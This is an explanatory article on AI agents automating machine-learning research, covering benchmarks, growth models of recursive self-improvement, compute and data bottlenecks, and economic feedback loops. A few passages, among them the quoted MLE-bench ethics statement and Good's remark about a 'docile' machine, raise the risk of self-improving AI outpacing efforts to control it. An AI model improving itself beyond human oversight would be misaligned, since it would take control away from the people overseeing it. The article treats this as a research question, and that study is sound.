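# Automating machine-learning research with AI agents: possible benefits, risks and what would count as a turning point

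## What it means to automate machine-learning research

Machine-learning research is the work of finding better ways to build and train AI systems. Automating it means handing parts of that work to AI, especially to AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. People have speculated about this since at least the 1960s, and by late 2026 it was everyday practice at the leading AI companies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents there write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

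*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced a test that sets agents 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Its ethics statement says that agents that do machine-learning research on their own could speed up science in fields such as healthcare and climate, as well as work on making AI models safe. It adds that agents capable of high-quality research "could mark a transformative step in the economy". It also warns that agents that can improve their own training code could raise the capabilities of the best models much faster than human researchers do, and that companies might then build models capable of catastrophic harm "without parallel developments in securing, aligning, and controlling such models".

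All three claims depend on agents that can do open-ended research, not just win competitions. The OpenAI team thought that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably do many open-ended tasks too. The best agent of 2024 won a medal in about one in six of the benchmark's competitions. But the team also listed a limitation that casts doubt on this inference, which is that Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a fixed score, while researchers often have to work these out themselves.

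### One turn of the research cycle

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides machine-learning research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. (This is Alan Chan of the research group GovAI, not the Chan of MLE-bench.) Suppose, for example, that a researcher is studying the learning rate, which controls the size of the small steps in which training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers. Developers usually lower the rate as training goes on, but the researcher suspects that lowering it later than usual would give a better model for the same computing power.

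Suppose the team has fifty such ideas and enough computing power to test ten. Agents can add ideas to the list and rank them, but people still decide which ones to test. Alan Chan's group cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

If the learning-rate idea is selected, the researcher needs to train small models that differ only in when the rate falls, using the same data for each, repeat the runs several times to rule out luck, and compare the models by a common score. An agent now usually writes and debugs the code for this. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code as of May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

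Running a small test can be as simple as typing a command. A large one runs on many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in. Alan Chan's group found in March 2026 that data on how well AI does this remained limited. Anthropic has since described a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and Claude traced the fault to a single obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. This is one success, chosen by the company that sells Claude, but research engineers used to spend much of their week on this kind of work.

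Suppose the new schedule performs slightly better. Agents can plot the results and look for patterns across runs. But it is still largely people who judge whether the improvement is real, whether it will hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether it is worth risking the next big training run on. Anthropic says humans still have the advantage in this kind of judgement, which includes picking worthwhile problems, deciding how far to trust a result and knowing when to give up on an approach.

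Agents are strongest in the middle of the cycle and weaker at its two ends. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, makes a similar distinction between jobs. AI then helped most with the tasks of research engineers, who build and run experiments, and less with those of research scientists, who form hypotheses and interpret surprises. Anthropic tests the middle of the cycle separately by giving each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring method in advance, so the result doesn't show whether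 Claude can pick a goal worth pursuing.

According to Anthropic's count, cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

### How researchers measure progress

If the new learning-rate schedule works, it raises algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute (the computing power spent on training) needed to reach a given level of capability. A recipe that produces an equally capable model with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a benchmark. The training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a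 factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates its growth from three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, though some estimates put the last figure at sixfold. Together, these trends increase effective compute 11.25-fold a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold. Agents doing the kind of research described above mainly affect algorithmic efficiency. If it tripled every six months instead of every year, and the other trends stayed the same, effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year.

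The Google DeepMind team also notes that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes that add up, and less from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This matters for automation because agents are good at finding small changes with measurable benefits.

Testing research ideas also takes computing power, called experiment compute, which is separate from the compute used to train the final model or run the agents. An agent might write the code for a hundred learning-rate schedules in an afternoon, but testing each one still takes time on the cluster. One of the main disputes about how fast automated research could go is whether agents can get around this limit, say by choosing better experiments.

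Algorithmic efficiency is about cost. Two other measures are commonly used for what models can do. One is the time horizon, developed by the independent evaluator METR. It is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. The horizon depends heavily on the stated probability. In March 2026 Alan Chan's group put the most advanced model's horizon at 80% reliability at only an hour and ten minutes. METR is also running out of long tasks. It put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the top of what its tests could measure.

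The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Raw scores are hard to compare over time because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and improving models reach the maximum scores on the easy ones. The index uses the benchmarks that models have in common to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Points on the scale don't translate naturally into hours or money. Cunningham and colleagues use the index in their calculations but warn that both it and the time horizon have flaws. One flaw relevant to research is that a model could score higher on either measure without getting better at choosing what to investigate.

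### Assistance, acceleration and full automation

Discussions of this subject often confuse four things: AI helping with research, AI progress speeding up, AI doing all of the research, and AI progress that keeps speeding up by itself. Each of these can happen without leading to the next.

In the learning-rate experiment, suppose the coding takes two days, the cluster run five and the analysis one. An agent that helped by doing the coding instantly would cut the total from eight days to six, though the researcher might lose some of the saved time checking the agent's work. The team could also run more experiments in parallel, but only if it had spare experiment compute. Even then, faster experiments may not mean faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the remaining problems took a third more work, a team working a third faster would solve them at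 the same rate as before.

AI progress can accelerate without full automation, while people still do much of the work, or without any help from AI if a company buys more chips. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a recent METR estimate that a year of progress at Anthropic had brought gains that would earlier have taken two years. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". According to the AI Security Institute, people were still setting research priorities at AI companies that same month.

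The step from full automation to self-sustaining acceleration is the one that people most often take for granted. Imagine that a company replaces a thousand researchers with agents that produce the same work for the same money. Its research is now fully automated and no faster than before. In practice the company would probably run far more than a thousand agents, since it can copy them; GovAI's paper puts the possible addition at the equivalent of millions of researchers, against the thousands who do this work today. That could bring a large jump in speed. But self-sustaining acceleration means progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing, and for that, each round of improvements has to help with the next by more than the next has become harder. (Growth models turn this into an exact condition.)

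These four things need not happen in a fixed order. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour constant, not at zero, so the acceleration could in principle begin while people still did part of the work. A company whose AI matched its researchers at equal cost could still keep the researchers, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

"Intelligence explosion" has a strict and a loose sense. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities become infinite in finite time, while GovAI's paper uses it to mean that years of progress are compressed into months or less. Only the loose sense could describe a real event. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions typically slow such growth into an S-curve. Nobody knows at what point that slowdown would begin in AI research.

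People use "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, even less consistently. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term in the 2000s, and its meanings now range from any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology, to full automation. Anthropic defines it narrowly, as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The AI Security Institute also ties the term to full automation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* focuses on systems that can modify their own behaviour. So when OpenAI sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts, and Anthropic writes "We are not there yet", the two companies may agree on the facts and differ only on the definition.

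Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in the phrase is. In the learning-rate example, an agent running on one model helps people build another, so no model rewrites itself. One way to avoid this problem is to define the phrase as AI improving AI in a way that strengthens its capacity to make the next improvement. By that definition, a better learning-rate schedule counts only if the model trained with it is also a better researcher.

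### Good's argument and its weak step

The idea that machines might improve machines without limit goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is short:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
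3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats this passage as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

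Steps 1 to 3 hold up well enough, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a machine that can design a better one may design one that is only slightly better. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on a scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever reaches 120. If each generation instead gained ten points, ability would climb steadily, or explode if each generation also took half as long as the one before. Good's conclusion requires the gain per year to keep growing, and his argument gives no reason to expect that.

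Later critics have attacked this gap in several ways. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised in 2016: it is unclear how to measure intelligence, returns to self-improvement may diminish, and there may be a physical upper bound. One of the review's replies is that powerful mental representations might let a machine quickly overtake people in the quality of its thinking. That may be true, but a machine could overtake people without going on to make ever larger gains.

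*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) goes further, arguing formally that a machine could not design a more intelligent one. It assumes that the designer knows its successor's code and knows that the successor is mathematically truthful. The paper measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. Under these assumptions each successor must rank below its designer, and any descending sequence of ordinals ends, so the chain of successors must end too. The paper allows that machines designing together might escape the result. Its assumptions also fit machine learning poorly, because developers have to test a trained model to find out what they have made, and they have no proof that it is truthful. The result therefore counts more against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow than against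 AI companies' current work.

Good began with a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, but the companies' agents already help to build their successors while falling far short of that. A feedback loop could therefore start much earlier than Good imagined, and start weak. Cunningham and colleagues note that it could stay weak if ideas become harder to find, or if bottlenecks such as human judgement or computing power for experiments limit research. The loop's strength depends on two factors that Good did not quantify, which are how much a more capable model speeds up research and how quickly the remaining improvements get harder.

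## Growth models: when faster AI research would feed on itself

Economists were measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find long before AI agents could do research. Their standard tool is an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. Others have since applied versions of it to computer hardware, farming and medicine, and most formal models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

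### The Jones model

Applied to AI, the equation links algorithmic efficiency, written A, to the amount of research labour, written L:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to add researchers at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given team can achieve.

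Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a team of 100 doubles algorithmic efficiency in a year. The same team would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the team would have to double every year.

When growth is steady, the return to research, λ/β, equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that this ratio is central to the long-run behaviour of any growth model that uses the equation.

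As long as β is above zero, the growth rate of A keeps falling if the research team stays the same size. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have usually needed more and more research to sustain steady growth, and that studies have found the same pattern in software and AI algorithms. So for AI progress to keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers, the extra research effort has to come from something else.

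### Adding the feedback loop

That something could be AI. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more research. To put this into the equation, replace L with total research effort, R, which combines human researchers, AI agents and experiment compute. Then add two elasticities:

- The capability response, b, is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.
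- The effort response, a, is the percentage by which total research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%.

A 1% improvement in algorithms then raises capabilities by b% and research effort by a × b%. If the elasticities stay constant, R is proportional to A^(ab), and the Jones equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λab − β)

Progress speeds up as A rises if the exponent is positive, meaning that λab is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

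(λ/β) × a × b > 1

The loop sustains itself only if the product of the return to research, the effort response and the capability response exceeds 1. If the product is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If it is below 1, growth slows over time, though less than it would without the AI. Agents could therefore do a lot of useful research without the loop sustaining itself.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition but let the elasticities change over time, so a loop that meets it today may not meet it next year.

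### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues then assign values to the terms in the condition. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), defining capability as the exponential of the score so that each extra point is the same proportional gain. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives a capability response of about 6.5, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same number of points.

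With those two values, the product exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the new model had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the effort response directly, but a rough estimate is possible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift in a survey. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. (The survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the two figures don't quite match.)

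Reaching the threshold would take nearly a twelvefold uplift over those 16 points. The threshold depends on the gain per point, so the same uplift spread over 25 points would fall short. Each point would then add only about 10%.

The 9% is also an average, and the effort response has probably been rising. Suppose that AI had made engineers only 15% more productive over the first eight points, and that the rest of the fourfold gain came over the next eight. Then the recent gain would be almost 16% per point, just above the threshold. Asking the same people the same question in two surveys a few months apart would give better evidence of the current state of the loop than one large uplift figure.

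### Why uplift overstates research effort

The calculation so far is too generous because it treats a fourfold uplift in labour as a fourfold rise in research effort. Labour is only one of the inputs to research, and the others don't quadruple when engineers work faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, and the shares stay constant, quadrupling labour raises total effort by about 60%, or only 3% per ECI point. Even a twelvefold uplift over 16 points would raise it by only about 5% per point.

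The uplift figure may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate very likely is, and a figure for some tasks can't be applied directly to the whole job. Instant coding, for instance, would shorten the learning-rate experiment only from eight days to six. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from the one behind the growth model, writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that, in general, AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

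A second way to estimate the effort response, which treats a better model as equivalent to extra copies of the old one, gives a similarly low answer. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer imply that one ECI point is equivalent to about 15–30% more agents. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running agents to get the effect on total research effort. If that share were a tenth, each point would add only 1.5–3%. To reach 15%, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running agents. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

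The threshold is uncertain too, largely because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows what happens at each rate of algorithmic efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, if research effort still triples every year and the capability response stays at 6.5.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
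|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining; used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest rate, the threshold falls below the 9% estimate, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. If labour is a third of research effort, though, the estimate drops to 3%, which is below the threshold in every row. So Cunningham and colleagues seem more likely than not to be right that the loop is getting stronger but isn't yet self-sustaining. Their conclusion depends on survey answers and on spending figures that the companies keep private.

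### If agents did all the research

The condition is simpler if AI can replace human researchers completely. Research effort is then roughly proportional to the number of agents, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many agents. The effort and capability responses therefore multiply to 1, so the condition depends only on the return to research. If this return is above 1 and nothing else limits research, progress keeps accelerating.

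Two reports from the research organisation Forethought start from this case. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson (2025), examines whether the return is above 1, meaning that software efficiency doubles more than once when cumulative research effort doubles. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Houlden (2025), estimates a roughly 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are partly guesses and assume full automation, whereas the 15% threshold can be tested while people still do much of the work.

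The evidence on the return itself is thin. Erdil and colleagues estimated it at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish and between 0.82 and 2.42 for computer vision. The chess estimate suggests that progress would fizzle out, while the range for vision is too wide to show whether it would.

Such estimates are fragile for reasons that more data may not fix. To estimate the return for chess, for instance, someone has to decide whether research effort includes only the people who write the leading chess engines or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow group often grows much faster, which makes the return look lower. Researchers may also credit people with gains that came from more computing power for experiments. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort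 made no difference.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that the Jones model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The model assumes a fixed amount of computing power for running the agents.

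Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. With the values Tadepalli uses, AI that could do half of the tasks would raise output at most sixfold, even if it cost nothing to run. At 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks, so each gets less.

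Tadepalli measures capability using the growth in METR's time horizons and an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length. The resulting return is 3.45, above the required 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, the return is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest and 85% in the fifth where it grew fastest.

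Tadepalli's 49% estimate is compatible with the finding that the loop isn't self-sustaining now. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop over the past two years, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over research tasks at recent rates. Tadepalli's estimate leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the 49% is the chance of an explosion if those shortages turn out not to matter.

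### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

A company's models could be improving very quickly without the loop being self-sustaining, and the reverse is also possible. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why with a number like the one that epidemiologists use for infections. An epidemic grows if each case leads to more than one new case, however many people are ill today. In the same way, AI progress amplifies itself if a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to more than its own size in further improvement. Burtsev's reproduction number is:

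reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ hardening

The potential gain is how much a better model could raise research productivity. Only part of this gain gets through, because people have to check the model's work, run its experiments and build the results into the next model. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult. If the potential gain is 3, the hardening is 2 and half of the gain gets through, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, and improvements fade out. If 80% got through, for example because people reviewed the agents' work faster, the same model would have a reproduction number of 1.2.

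Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change the reproduction number, so a steep benchmark curve is weak evidence of self-amplification. A flat curve isn't strong evidence against it, because amplification just above the threshold is too slow to see.

Even well above the threshold, the time it takes to build the next model limits the speed of growth. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, no matter how much research the agents do in between. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise the limit to about fivefold a year.

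In the model, several companies can also cross the threshold together when none could alone. For example, if two labs each had a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gained another 0.4 from every unit of improvement at the other through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair would be 1.1. Estimates based on one company's data would miss this. But nobody has yet measured most of the quantities in Burtsev's model, and its simulations are illustrations rather than forecasts.

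### Would experiments run short of computing power?

The most common objection to the idea that faster AI research would feed on itself is that compute for experiments is limited, and the number of agents can grow much faster than the supply of chips needed to test their ideas.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) make the answer depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute, for example by designing better experiments, and an explosion only requires the return to research to be above 1, as in the Forethought reports. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and an explosion would be possible only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, human researchers could set off an explosion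 without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the number from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. The labs bought far more compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, labour and compute are good substitutes and the objection fails.

But the leading models also grew much larger over those years, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages even as computing power became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for the size of the leading models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without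 extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, one for each lab and year. The figures for experiment compute are especially weak, because Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how it compared with training compute, for OpenAI in 2024. They applied that ratio, one to three, to every lab in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. An error of constant size wouldn't affect the results. But if the true ratio changed over time, the estimates from both versions could be wrong, and the one that adjusts for model size could be badly wrong, because it assumes in effect that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed.

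The usual reply to the objection is that agents could learn more from small experiments. If a lab can reliably predict how a full-sized model will behave from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-sized test. If agents became steadily better at such predictions, labs could learn more and more from a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and Wu's model includes this kind of prediction but assumes its quality stays constant, so it neither supports nor rules out the reply.

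A shortage of compute might also arrive too late to prevent a large jump. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight in research today and that agents then provide unlimited labour. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the shortage of compute would stop research effort from growing more than twofold if the elasticity were 0.5, or more than 512-fold if it were 0.9. Neither value allows endless acceleration, because both are below 1. Labs could estimate the elasticity more precisely by giving randomly chosen teams extra agents or extra compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

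### Gains that appear only in large models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that how much a better algorithm helps depends on scale. Growth models usually assume that it helps equally at any scale. The researchers started with an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the sources of those gains.

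Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, switching one feature at a time back to an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer features cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made models 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test themselves, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

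The missing gains seem to come from scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues raised the accuracy that both had to reach. They then extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

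This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while leading models in 2023 had many billions. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the measured trends, and the study doesn't cover reasoning models or anything else since 2023. But if the pattern holds and the number of chips is fixed, the best new algorithms might bring little benefit without larger training runs, and agents testing ideas on small models might not notice them. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a limit set by the available training compute.

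Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that labs may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. If chips ran short, researchers and agents would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do. This is plausible but untested. The historical rate of progress comes from a period when compute grew every year, and there is no comparable record for a period when it didn't.

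### Running out of data

Part of what counts as algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it is. If he is right, agents that write better code would be speeding up the less important part of the work. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they report a comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, while a newer one might bring a tenfold gain.

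How serious this is depends on the kind of data. Filtering web text more carefully seems to help only once. Later in training, though, models learn by attempting tasks and getting feedback, and agents could help build those tasks. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

A shortage of data could therefore limit the range of capabilities that the loop improves without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most economic work needs. Only the narrow ones are part of the loop. Agents could keep getting better at speeding up training runs while barely improving at tasks such as managing a project, for which good training data are scarce and success is hard to check. But a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples,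 which would ease the data shortage in other areas.

### Temporary growth spurts

The loop could also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing power, and that agents can improve only one of them. If they make that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. If they make it a hundred times as efficient, the overall gain rises only to 1.98 times, and it can never reach 2. Progress might look like an explosion at first, but it would slow down as the unimproved process came to take up most of the computing power. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency.

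Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It quickly takes the fruit it can reach, after which more hours or more robots of the same kind add very little. METR results reported by Cunningham and colleagues fit this picture. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but had almost stopped making progress by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' progress slowed much less as spending rose. This limit on agents also weakens a second possible loop, in which agents make themselves cheaper to run so that more of them can work, because extra agents of the same ability would soon run out of improvements to find.

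A more capable model can find improvements that earlier models could not, so each new generation might bring its own spurt of progress. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as an approach to AI nears its limits, until the reproduction number falls back below 1. A discovery on the scale of the transformer could raise those limits and restart the process.

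## Growth models: when the wider economy would change

The models so far hold the supply of chips fixed. In practice, AI companies keep buying more, which creates a second feedback loop, through the economy. Better AI raises economic output, some of the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Automated research would be an economic turning point if the two loops together made the economy's growth rate rise from year to year.

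### From better models to more chips

The effect of chips on AI is the best-measured part of this loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that capabilities have risen steadily with it. In principle, higher output leads to more chips because a richer company or country can afford more of them, though politics can interfere. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Much less is known about how better AI affects output. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much a gain in capabilities raises GDP.

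So far investors have supplied most of the money, in the hope of future revenue. They can't keep increasing it at the current rate for long. If spending on AI hardware started at 1% of a country's output and grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the Google DeepMind report, while output stayed flat, it would take up nearly all of that output after five years. Long before then, either spending would have to slow down or AI would have to raise output enough to pay for it.

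This loop is also slower than the one inside AI research, because data centres and power stations take years to build. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that feedback loops beyond algorithmic progress may take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months in the fastest scenarios for self-improving AI.

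### How much work machines would have to do

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), worked out how much automation it would take for growth to explode. (The two Joneses are Benjamin and Charles, the economists from the previous section.) Let g be the share of tasks in producing goods and services that machines do, and r the share of research tasks that they do. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, but now across the whole economy. In the simplest case, where 1% more ideas directly raise output by 1%, growth explodes if:

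1/(1 − g) × r/β > 1

The first factor is the effect of ideas on machines. New ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines raise output again, so 1% more ideas eventually lead to 1/(1 − g)% more machines. The second factor is the effect of machines on ideas: 1% more machines eventually lead to r/β% more ideas. Growth keeps speeding up if the product of the two factors, r/(β(1 − g)), is greater than 1, because a 1% increase in ideas then eventually leads to a further increase of more than 1%.

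This example uses a value of 3 for β, which *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adopts from earlier research. In this version of the model, g equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which the paper puts at 42% for US private business in 2023. The table assumes that machines did the same share of research.

| Production tasks done by machines | Research tasks done by machines | Strength of the loop |
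|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 0.24 |
| 42% | 100% | 0.57 |
| 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 42% | 1.40 |

With these values, automating all research and nothing else more than doubles the strength of the loop but leaves it well below 1. Automating 90% of production takes it above 1 without further automating research. In their review of the field, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it.

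Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett apply this thinking to AI companies' plans in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue that deliberate research explains only a modest part of economic growth and investment in equipment explains much of the rest. They also expect that AI able to do everything a researcher does could do most other jobs too, so the economy would already be changing by the time research was fully automated.

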